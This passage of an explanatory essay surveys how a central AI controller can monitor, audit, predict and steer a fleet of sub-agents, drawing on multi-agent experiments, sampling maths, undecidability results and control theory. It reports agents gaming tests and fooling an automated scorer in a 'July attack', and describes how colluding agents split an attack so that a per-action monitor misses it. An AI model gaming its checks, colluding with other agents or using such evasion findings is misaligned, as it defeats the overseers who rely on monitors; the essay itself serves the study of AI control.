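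So an AI centre can discount a bad source without a warning, though how well it does so depends heavily on the model. But the set-up made the task easier, because three of the four scouts were honest and the liar followed a script instead of adapting its lies to what the others had reported. Several liars that back each other up would be harder to discount.

The experiment's design also provided the overlap between reports. In the example tree, each worker reports on its own task to one sub-manager, so no other report would contradict a false one. To have two honest machines for each lying one, the centre would need three machines watching everything it monitors, which triples the reporting. The experiment also scored only the listener's decisions. A listener can choose good routes by giving less weight to a scout it suspects, but a centre has to be sure which machine is lying if it wants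 to stop it.

In the tests in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), the accuracy of nearly all models dropped sharply when they misidentified which of their peers was reliable. The models still sometimes rejected wrong answers from the peer they had chosen.

### Facts that stay with one agent

Anthropic's other experiment tests almost the opposite skill. Groups of four agents choose between two options in a scenario such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but each agent also holds facts the others lack, and together these private facts favour the right one. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

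Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group chose the right option about 85% of the time when the agents ran on Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time when they ran on the other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent deciding alone with all the facts was nearly always right, so the decisions themselves were easy.

The experiment shows that a decisive fact known to only one member of a group can fail to affect the outcome, even when nobody is lying. It did not test an AI centre, because each group consisted of four equals who talked and voted. But a centre that relies on its subordinates to volunteer what matters has the same weakness.

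Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried to find out where the facts get lost. Across 65 tasks of this kind and 15 models, groups were 30% accurate, compared with 81% for single agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues then tested two remedies on 18 of the tasks. In one, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In the other, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round.

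| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24% | 71% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed at the start | 93% | 98% |

The secretary could summarise only what agents had already disclosed. A centre that reads summaries has the same limit, and these numbers are a rough guide to how much it can miss. Telling the agents to share everything was not enough either. GPT-4.1 groups given that instruction reached 47% in a test on three tasks, so an order to report fully is a weak substitute for software that copies the facts directly.

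A centre can also ask better questions. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that follows the agents' discussion and decides after each message what the group needs next. It can ask for a fact no agent has mentioned, challenge the leading answer, or call on the agent that has spoken least, but it never answers the task itself. Averaged over 12 models, the best version reached 83% accuracy, compared with 26% when the agents took turns. That version chose its moves by fixed rules, without a language model. Removing its ability to call on quiet agents hurt performance most.

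This is better evidence about a centre than the leaderless groups provide, and it is encouraging. However, all the agents in these tests were willing to answer truthfully when asked. A destructive subordinate can withhold the fact or invent another.

Anthropic notes that the two skills conflict. Making a model more sceptical should help it with the lying scout, but will also make it quicker to dismiss a lone agent that contradicts all the others, even though that agent may be the only one telling the truth in a swarm that has turned destructive.

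### Inspecting a random sample

A centre that cannot trust reports can inspect some machines thoroughly, for instance by reading their full records. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 machines are destructive, it inspects 50 at random, and inspections are always accurate.

The chance of success is one minus the chance of missing all ten destructive machines. The first machine inspected is harmless with probability 990/1,000. If it is, 989 of the remaining 999 machines are harmless, so the next one is harmless with probability 989/999. Multiplying 50 such fractions, down to 941/951, gives a 0.597 chance of missing all ten. The audit therefore has about a 40% chance of finding at least one destructive machine.

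With *N* machines, *D* of them destructive, and *n* inspections, the formula is:

P(at least one found) = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* machines from *N*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only harmless machines.

A shortcut gives nearly the same result. Each destructive machine has a 95% chance of being outside a sample of 50, so the probability of missing all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. To reduce that probability to 5%, the centre needs (1 − *n*/1,000)¹⁰ to be at most 0.05, which gives *n* = 259, compared with 258 from the exact formula. The centre must therefore inspect about a quarter of the fleet to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the ten.

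The centre can find one destructive machine and still miss most of the others, because a sample contains destructive machines only in proportion to its size. With ten destructive machines among 1,000, a sample of 50 contains half a destructive machine on average. When the centre finds at least one in a sample of that size, it finds 1.2 on average and misses almost nine. With a sample of 260, it still misses more than seven on average. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, it would have to inspect 995 machines.

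Catching one of the ten destructive machines can help the centre find the others if they went wrong for a shared reason. If the centre discovers a flaw in the captured machine's prompt, it can search for every machine with that prompt. If the machine took orders from a coordinator, its messages may identify others. If the ten went wrong independently, the centre learns nothing from the first about where the other nine are.

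The centre's chance of finding a destructive worker also depends on how it draws the sample. For convenience, it might pick 5 of its 100 sub-managers and inspect all ten workers under each, which is also 50 inspections. If the ten destructive workers all belong to one captured sub-manager, the centre has only a 5% chance of finding any of them, though a successful audit would find all ten. Picking 50 workers individually at random gives a 40% chance of finding at least one, however the destructive workers are spread.

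Inspections also miss some destructive machines. If an inspection recognises one only 60% of the time, the chance that 50 inspections catch at least one falls from 40% to about 26%.

### How well monitors spot a faulty sub-agent

Yang and colleagues measured how well an AI model can check programming agents' reports against the full record. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built a detector on the same model and gave it guidance based on the kinds of false claims they had seen before. The detector caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. However, it needs the full record, so a centre that receives only the reports could not use it.

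Reading every record with a second model takes a lot of computation. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a monitor that needs far less and follows simple measurements of each step, such as how uncertain the model was about its own words. It caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. A deterministic check on the same runs caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs.

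A false-alarm rate of 17% is too high for a large fleet. If the same rates applied to 1,000 machines, 10 of them destructive, the monitor would flag about 5 of the destructive machines and 168 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A centre that stopped every flagged machine would lose about a sixth of its fleet and still leave nearly half of the destructive machines running.

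Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested monitors on teams of agents that fix software in a shared workspace. When one agent secretly worked for an attacker, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs. A weaker model that judged each action separately and could block it cut that to 12%. When two agents worked together on the attack, it succeeded 30% of the time with or without that monitor. Each agent's actions could look harmless on their own, and the harm came from their combination.

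The monitor also blocked at least one legitimate action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. A less sensitive setting eliminated the false alarms, but the single attacker's success rate rose back to 30%. Hagag and colleagues used attacks that did not adapt to the monitor, which they expect made the defences look more effective than they are.

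Errors at the start of a job are harder to locate than later ones. Chen and colleagues tested a model on failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with one orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists. The model found the right step in 52% of cases when the failure began in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it began in the first third. Early errors are also common. In the largest set of runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through.

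The agents noticed a problem and responded to it in 34 of the 95 runs Wang and colleagues studied, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief that caused the loop, and the loop came back in another form.

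## How far the centre can predict what they will do

A monitor usually catches a destructive sub-agent after the damage has begun. A centre that could predict which sub-agents would turn destructive could withhold work from them beforehand. Mathematicians have known since the mid-twentieth century that no method can make such predictions correctly for every possible program. How much this matters depends on how far a centre can restrict the sub-agents whose behaviour it has to predict.

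### The limit from computability

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the *halting problem*. If a checker could do it, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way. Running a program and waiting is not a reliable test either, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

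*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) extended the argument to harm. Adding a harmful action to the end of a calculation produces a program that causes harm exactly when the calculation finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given program will cause harm could therefore decide whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing had proved impossible. No such procedure can exist, so the question of harm is *undecidable*.

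Henry Rice had proved a more general theorem in 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can determine for every program whether it behaves that way. One such behaviour is outputting an order to delete customer records. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

All these results apply to methods that must work for every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. A centre has to predict only a thousand particular machines, and it may be able to choose ones that are easy to predict. The theorems also do not rule out a method that is usually right, or one that sometimes gives no answer.

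Engineers do prove that some programs are safe, for instance in train scheduling, but only when they can tightly restrict the program and its inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this approach for superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, because it would take the state of the world as its input. That objection is much weaker for a sub-agent whose only job is to delete test files.

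### Machines designed for checking

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should build AI systems from parts they have already proved safe, and should guarantee that every system stops. A neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it always finishes. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because even 300 bits allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

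Melo and colleagues' less demanding solution is a filter, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Because an agent runs its model in a loop that may never end, they add a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the checking program. A centre would need one that recognises when a proposed command would cause serious damage, which is much of the original problem.

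The judge is easier to write when the rule concerns specific actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for PocketFlow, a small software framework that connects a language model to its tools. The computer-checked proof shows that the framework never carries out an action that breaks the policy. It makes no assumption about the model, which may request any action the framework recognises. If the policy forbids deleting customer records, the centre can know that a worker will not delete them through the framework, without having to predict whether it will try.

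The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified software. It does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware, and it cannot ensure that an agent's reports are true. A proof about permitted actions would have prevented the July agents' message board only if someone had thought to count leaving a message in the package service as an action.

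For properties that are harder to enforce at the boundary, checking the agent itself soon takes a lot of computation. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that safety becomes decidable if an agent's memory, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools are all limited, provided that a program can recognise a dangerous request. If any one of these limits is removed, the problem is undecidable again.

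Even a tiny agent can be hard to check. If an agent remembers only its last ten entries, each a digit from 0 to 9, a checker that can only test its responses may need to try about 10 billion situations, because the one dangerous response could come in the last. Access to the agent's code does not solve the problem in general. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking an agent from its code is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. However, these are worst cases, and a simple agent may be much easier to check.

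Checking agents one at a time also misses dangers that arise when they interact. Franco and Gershenson give the example of an agent that only sends a number and another that does something dangerous only when it receives a particular number. Each is safe alone, but the pair is dangerous if the numbers match. Franco and Gershenson prove that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. A centre with 1,000 workers would have to check every pair, and also about 166 million groups of three. Unlike a company whose agents deal with strangers, though, the centre may be able to read every agent's full records.

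The centre could hand this checking to another AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this only moves the problem, since a supervisor able to check a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs checking. He also argues that certifying one version of a system does not automatically certify whatever the system changes itself into. Even if both arguments are right and nobody can prove that a supervisor catches every destructive plan, one that catches most of them is still worth having.

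### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A machine can follow known rules exactly and still be impossible to predict for long. This happens when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, which mathematicians call *sensitivity to initial conditions*.

Let δ be the error in the centre's first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow, known as the *Lyapunov exponent*. After a time *t*, the error is about δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error the centre can tolerate, its forecast is useful until δe^(λt) = Δ. Solving for *t* gives the *prediction horizon*:

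t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a centre knows a drone's position to within 1 centimetre, can tolerate an error of 10 metres, and faces errors that grow at a rate of λ = 0.5 per minute. Δ/δ is 1,000, so the horizon is ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 14 minutes. Sensors a thousand times more precise would raise Δ/δ to a million and the horizon to about 28 minutes.

A thousandfold improvement in sensor precision extends the prediction horizon by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however precise the first sensors were. Another thousandfold improvement would again add only 14 minutes. Halving λ would double both the original horizon and the extra time, so making a machine more stable can be better than measuring it more precisely.

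According to *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), the horizon is an upper limit for any predictor. Practitioners usually expect to predict less far ahead. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the convention that forecasts are meaningful for only two or three times 1/λ, which would be four to six minutes for this drone.

The limit applies only when λ is positive. If a drone keeps correcting its course towards a fixed path, its errors shrink, and the centre may be able to predict its position until the battery runs out. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, notes that Lyapunov exponents strictly describe extremely small errors over very long times. It also assumes an outside observer, to avoid the problem of a system predicting itself. A centre doesn't meet that assumption, because its orders change what its subordinates do.

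### Small changes in groups of language models

Language models are only partly like this drone. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. Most changes had no effect, but a few caused a sudden jump. When the model was almost evenly divided between two next words, its preferred word differed between neighbouring test points about 16% of the time. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found similar jumps when two nearly identical runs of a reasoning model first chose different words. Because a model picks from a fixed set of words, that study could not reliably estimate a single λ for the whole process.

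Groups of agents can amplify such differences. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. Exact repeats on the researchers' own hardware gave identical results. But rewording the scenario without changing its meaning made the discussions diverge, and they often ended in a different recommendation.

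Shimao and colleagues also repeated one scenario on commercial AI services with the prompt unchanged and randomness set to its minimum. The repeats still drifted apart, with estimated growth rates of 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the committee. At those rates, a difference would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 5 over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20. That is fairly slow, and they do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

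At the slower rate, the formula implies that a thousandfold gain in precision would let the centre predict another 312 rounds. A centre could not achieve that gain, because even the smallest edit changes at least one character, so nobody can make a change of wording a thousand times smaller.

Shimao and colleagues found that differences grew more slowly in all four scenarios tested when agents could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15. A centre could make its subordinates more predictable by limiting how much of one another's work they read, though they would also miss useful information.

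The centre does not need to predict every word. In a follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly altered a model's internal state while it was writing. This changed the text that followed in 604 of 5,120 trials when two candidates for the next word were almost tied, and in none of 2,560 trials when one word was clearly ahead.

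They then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. The wording stayed different in all 15 discussions, but only 3 ended with a different decision. The researchers selected these cases, so 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often the decision changes. The cases do show that a forecast of the decision can stay correct long after a forecast of the exact words has failed.

### Predicting a subordinate that is more capable

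When a sub-agent is better than the centre at some task, the centre cannot predict each of its actions, but it may be able to predict the result if it knows what the sub-agent is trying to achieve. Similarly, a novice chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. A novice who could predict them all would play just as well as the grandmaster.

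Fallenstein and Soares called this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection* in a 2015 paper, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why it is hard to put into mathematics. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its information. No other agent could then reason better from the same facts, so the theory cannot represent a more capable subordinate.

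In July, reasoning about the agents' aims would have helped OpenAI predict that many agents with impossible tasks would look for another way to pass. The sudden switch to Hugging Face would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on what a few agents happened to discover.

Predicting what a worker will do from its aim can fail if the centre has the aim wrong. Suppose the forecast is based on the assumption that a worker is trying to fix a program, when it is trying to make the program's tests pass. The forecast will be right as long as fixing the program is the easiest way to pass the tests. A more capable worker is more likely to find an easier way, so the error matters most with the most capable workers, which are also the hardest for the centre to predict.

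### Trusting a successor's proofs

A centre may want to let a subordinate act on conclusions that the centre has not checked. For example, a centre might take an action only after proving that the action is safe, and want to appoint a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. To justify the appointment, the centre needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

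Löb's theorem, from 1955, is an obstacle to predicting what the sub-agents will do. According to the theorem, if a system can prove the sentence "if *S* is provable in this system, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S* itself.

The proof uses Kurt Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If we add the assumption "*S* is false" to the system, the enlarged system can prove that *S* is not provable in the original one. This is equivalent to proving that the added assumption leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that *S* is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so the original system can prove *S*.

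*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that unless a proof system can already prove a statement, it cannot prove that its proofs of that statement would be correct. If the centre's system could prove its own proofs correct on every subject, it could therefore prove every statement, including "it is safe to delete the customer records". A centre with this limit gains nothing by delegating the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

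A centre can still trust a subordinate that uses a weaker proof system than its own. In a tree with three handovers, the system would have to get weaker three times, which may be acceptable. The obstacle is more serious for an AI that designs a successor, which designs another, with no planned end.

Researchers have since found partial answers:

- Adding a concept of truth to the proof system does not help, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), because Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system too.
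- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and presents two new ones that avoid it.
- *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers agents that revise estimates in response to arguments instead of requiring proofs. It finds it plausible that such an agent could trust itself, but leaves open how the agent would work.

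Trust without good reason causes a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. *Embedded Agency* describes how an agent can put off a task forever because it always trusts its future self to do it later. The positive results the paper reports apply only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any outcome above a set threshold.

Today's orchestrators delegate without first requiring a proof. The Löbian obstacle limits how certain a centre can be about a worker, but it is no reason to reject trust based on the worker's record.

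### A centre that runs the same model

If the centre and its sub-agents run the same model, the centre can predict what a sub-agent will do by starting another copy, giving it the sub-agent's prompt and history, and observing its behaviour. How well this works depends on how similarly copies behave.

Sub-agents can make very similar choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents running the same model start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a swarm told to make something impressive, over half of the agents picked one of the same two types of program.

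The branch names give a rough idea of how useful a copy would be. A centre that knew the most common name could correctly predict 60% of the agents' choices. If it instead ran one copy and assumed another agent would choose the same name, it would be right between 35% and 50% of the time, depending on how the other 12 agents chose. That is high for a free choice among many possible names, but too low for deciding which workers to trust with customer records.

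Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. A worker's history grows with every step, so a copy of the worker also needs an up-to-date record of that history to keep predicting what the worker will do.

The committee experiments give mixed evidence on whether a shared model helps. Without assigned roles, repeated discussions drifted apart at a rate of 0.022 per round when all five agents ran the same model, and 0.095 when they ran different ones. With assigned roles, the rates were almost equal, at 0.054 and 0.052. These figures, from one scenario, suggest that a shared model may help less in a hierarchy where each agent has its own role. They also measure how repeatable a group's discussions are, which is only indirect evidence about prediction. To test prediction directly, researchers would have to ask a model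 to forecast a copy's choices and compare its accuracy with that of a different model given the same information.

Sharing a model also has a drawback, because a false message that misleads a worker will probably mislead its copy as well. The centre might then predict the worker's action correctly but see nothing wrong with it. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch. A centre could follow this advice and still use a copy to predict what a worker will do, as long as a different model judges whether the predicted action is acceptable.

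A subordinate that runs the centre's own model could also use it to make the centre's predictions fail. Franco and Gershenson prove that for any predictor there is an agent that it always predicts wrongly, because the agent runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite. The subordinate already has much of what it would need to do this, though most destructive subordinates would have no reason to.

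### When all the copies fail together

The centre also has to predict what happens when many subordinates make the same choice at once. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. A single agent doing this might have been harmless, but in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

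Averages hide this danger. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether the machines fail independently or all share one fault that strikes them together. In every other respect the two fleets are very different:

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
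| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 100 days in a row with no failures | practically zero | 90% |
| Chance of losing the whole fleet at once within a year | practically zero | 31% |

The centre can plan for a few failures a day if faults are independent, and it will almost never see five or more. The shared fault will probably cause no failures for months and then make the whole fleet fail in one day, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

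Backup machines are also much less useful if they share a fault. If each machine is faulty on 1 day in 1,000 and three vote on each decision, a majority will be faulty on about 3 days in a million, provided their faults are independent. If the three are copies with a shared fault, they will all be faulty on the same 1 day in 1,000, as often as a single machine.

The centre could divide its fleet into ten groups of 100, running different models whose faults are unrelated. On average, one sub-agent a day would still fail. The chance of losing at least one group on a given day would be about 1%, but losing all ten on the same day would be almost impossible. However, the centre would have to learn to predict ten different models, and could itself run the same model as only one of the groups.

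Running agents on different models also does not guarantee that their faults will be unrelated. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a code repository that every agent reads, could turn many of them destructive at the same time. In the July attack, agents on two different models went wrong together.

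## How many machines one centre can steer

A centre that can predict a worker is about to go wrong still has to choose an order that will help and send it in time. It can usually do this for one worker, but with 1,000 workers, each with its own problem, it may not have enough time, attention or radio capacity. Control theory sets some minimum requirements, and experiments with language-model agents show how coordination work grows with group size.

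### Enough different orders

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out one of the earliest requirements, the *law of requisite variety*. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) explains it with a game played on a table of letters. A disturbance determines the row. The controller sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. No letter appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes.

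Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and the controller wants the same outcome every time. It can manage this for at most three rows, by using a different column for each. On the fourth row it has to reuse a column, which produces a new letter. Over all nine rows there will be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. If we measure variety in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities), the division becomes a subtraction:

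V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Suppose that every minute, each of the 1,000 workers in the example tree is either on track or off track in one of seven ways, each needing a different correction. It takes 3 bits to specify which of these eight states a worker is in, or 3,000 bits for all the workers. If the centre's orders can carry only 300 bits a minute, at least 2,700 bits of deviation will remain.

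If each worker is off track only 1% of the time, the centre needs far fewer bits, about 109 a minute on average. It needs fewer still if all the workers share a flaw and go off track together in the same way, because the same correction then works for all of them. However, a shared failure does its damage all at once, and the correction works only if the workers still obey.

Ashby also showed that a controller cannot correct more than its communication channels can carry. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing each division's manoeuvres takes a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can deliver a total of 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and the general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. The enemy's manoeuvres total ten million bits a day, so the intelligence covers at most 6% of that and the orders less than 4%. Ashby applied the same reasoning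 to Hitler and put his power to regulate Germany at "1 man-power".

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller can have less variety than the disturbances it faces, because some disturbances die away without any response. The common short version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, is therefore wrong in general. A bacterium, for example, has only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Likewise, if software blocks every command to delete customer records, the centre doesn't need an order to correct workers that try to delete them.

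### Enough information per second

Ashby's basic formula leaves out how fast a deviation grows. Nair, Evans and colleagues take up the missing question in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asking what minimum rate of feedback, in bits per unit of time, can stabilise a system.

Suppose a drone's position error doubles every second unless the centre corrects it. If the centre knows the error to within a range 1 metre wide, a second later that range is 2 metres wide. With one bit of information, the centre can learn which half the error is in, which narrows the range back to 1 metre. One bit per second therefore keeps the centre's uncertainty constant, and the centre needs slightly more than that to bring the drone under control.

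The *data-rate theorem* extends this to a system with many separate ways of drifting, called *modes*. In each step, the error in mode *i* grows by a factor λᵢ. The centre can stabilise the system only if its data rate *R*, in bits per step, satisfies

*R* > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

where the sum includes only the unstable modes, the ones that don't shrink by themselves. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit Nair and Evans with proving that this rate is both necessary and sufficient for a linear system. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions.

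The reason is the same as for the single drone. The system's possible states form a region, and each step multiplies the region's volume by the product of the unstable λᵢ. With a message of *R* bits, the centre can narrow the true state down to one of at most 2ᴿ parts of the region. The region shrinks only if 2ᴿ is larger than the product, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

For 1,000 independent drones whose errors all double every second, each λᵢ is 2 and each logarithm is 1, so the centre needs more than 1,000 bits per second in total. Identical firmware does not reduce this, because each drone still has its own error. Sahai and Mitter prove in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that, over noisy links, every unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

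A phone call carries more than 1,000 bits per second, so a working radio link could easily meet this requirement, but a human operator who had to read the information could not. Ashby estimated that printed English carries about 10 bits per word and that people read about 200 words a minute, or about 33 bits per second. Even if every word were useful, one operator could keep up with only about 33 of these drones.

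A centre can steer far more machines if they are more stable. If the errors doubled every minute instead of every second, all 1,000 drones together would need only about 17 bits per second, which one operator could read. A drone that corrects its own course needs no bits from the centre for that. Likewise, if each sub-manager keeps its own ten workers stable, the centre has to correct only the errors the sub-managers leave.

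The theorem gives no number for a swarm of language-model agents, because nobody has measured how fast their departures from orders grow. *Invariance Properties* explains that even for ordinary nonlinear machines, keeping a system near one chosen state is a different problem from bringing it under control from any starting point. But the additive part of the result probably still applies to language-model agents, so a thousand agents with unrelated problems would need about a thousand times as much attention as one.

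### A few leaders for many followers

A centre could save effort by steering a few machines and relying on the others to follow. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, studied how many machines in a network need their own control signal for a controller to bring the whole network into any state. They call these machines *driver nodes*. Their method is called *structural* because it uses only the pattern of connections and works for almost any connection strengths.

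The first step in finding the number of drivers is to draw an arrow from each machine to every machine it influences. The next is to keep as many arrows as possible while making sure no machine has more than one going out or more than one coming in. Every machine left without an incoming arrow is a driver. If every machine has an incoming arrow, the network still needs one driver.

A line of 1,000 machines in which each influences the next needs only one driver. A network in which a centre influences 1,000 workers directly needs 1,000 drivers, because the centre can keep only one of its arrows, which leaves 999 workers and the centre itself without an incoming one. A change in the centre's state pushes all the workers at once in fixed proportions, so it can't move one worker without moving the others. The example tree also needs 1,000 drivers, because the centre, the managers and the sub-managers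 can keep only one arrow each, which gives 111 of the 1,111 machines an incoming arrow. A hierarchy therefore doesn't reduce the number of separate signals the centre needs to steer every worker independently.

Liu and colleagues found that the number of drivers in real networks depends mainly on how many connections each node has. Sparse networks with uneven connections were the hardest to control, while dense, even ones needed few drivers. In networks of genes that regulate one another, about 80% of the nodes had to be drivers. The drivers tended not to be the best-connected nodes, so a centre that steers its best-connected agents may be steering the wrong ones.

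These counts depend heavily on the assumptions. If each machine also has internal behaviour that changes at its own rate, the network can include an arrow from each machine to itself, and a single driver may be enough in theory. A single driver could still be useless in practice because of the energy required. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found that driving every node directly is feasible, but that with a single driver the energy needed to reach some states grows exponentially with the size of the network.

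Steering the machines is much easier if the centre wants them all to do the same thing. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) reviews a method called *pinning control*, in which the controller holds a few nodes in the desired state and the connections pull the rest towards it.

A few animals can steer a large group without a central controller. In 2005, Iain Couzin and co-authors simulated groups in which each animal keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours and otherwise moves towards them and matches their direction. A few *informed* animals also have a preferred direction, such as the way to food, but the others do not know which animals are informed. Informed animals that gave too much weight to their own direction left the group behind. The larger the group, the smaller the share of informed animals it needed to travel accurately. They also noted that about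 5% of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest. At that rate, 50 informed drones could lead a swarm of 1,000.

Both results assume that followers respond to their neighbours in a known way. To calculate which signals to send to its drivers, a centre needs to know which machines influence which, and how strongly. In Couzin's simulations, followers always turn with their neighbours, whatever the direction. A destructive sub-agent may ignore its neighbours, which cuts off any machine that depended on it for direction. Or it may do the opposite of what they do, which sends those machines the wrong way.

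The agents in the July attack did not reliably follow any one leader. PHASEONE[big]'s share of the assignments soon fell, and most agents joined to further their own tasks. A centre could try to lead such agents by offering them incentives, but so could an outsider who captured 50 of them.

### Long chains and crowded centres

Orders can also lose some of their meaning on the way down. Williamson (1967) used this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* to explain why companies do not keep growing. In his model, every manager directs the same number of people, and only a fixed fraction of what top management intends survives each step down the hierarchy. If 90% survives each step, about 73% (0.9³) survives three.

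The centre can shorten the chain by having each controller direct more machines:

| Arrangement of 1,000 workers | Machines each controller directs | Handovers | Intention that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre directs every worker | 1,000 | 1 | 90% |
| One layer of managers | about 32 | 2 | 81% |
| The example tree | 10 | 3 | 73% |
| Pairs at every level | 2 | 10 | 35% |

Direct control looks best here only because the table assumes that a controller with 1,000 subordinates is as careful with each order as one with 10. The tree does better if overload reduces the survival rate under direct control to below 73%.

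The model limits the size of a company because each new layer makes every worker less useful. Suppose a worker is worth its cost only when at least 60% of the intention reaches it. At 90% per handover, four handovers leave 66% and five leave 59%, so a company with ten subordinates per manager would stop growing at 10,000 workers. The result depends heavily on the survival rate. At 99% per handover, 97% of the intention would survive the example tree, and at 70% only 34% would.

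Nobody seems to have measured this rate for language-model agents. The calculation also assumes that nothing restores what an earlier handover lost. But a centre can attach its original order to every task, so that each worker reads it alongside the manager's version. This should reduce the loss, though each worker then has more to read, and a captured manager could remove the original.

Calvo and Wellisz later argued that loss of control can limit a company's size only if employees know when they are being monitored. If they can't tell, the number of layers sets no limit in their model, so random inspections that workers cannot detect may allow a deeper hierarchy. But this assumes that employees who might be monitored will do their jobs. The July agents expected an automated scorer to read everything they did, so they looked for ways to fool it.

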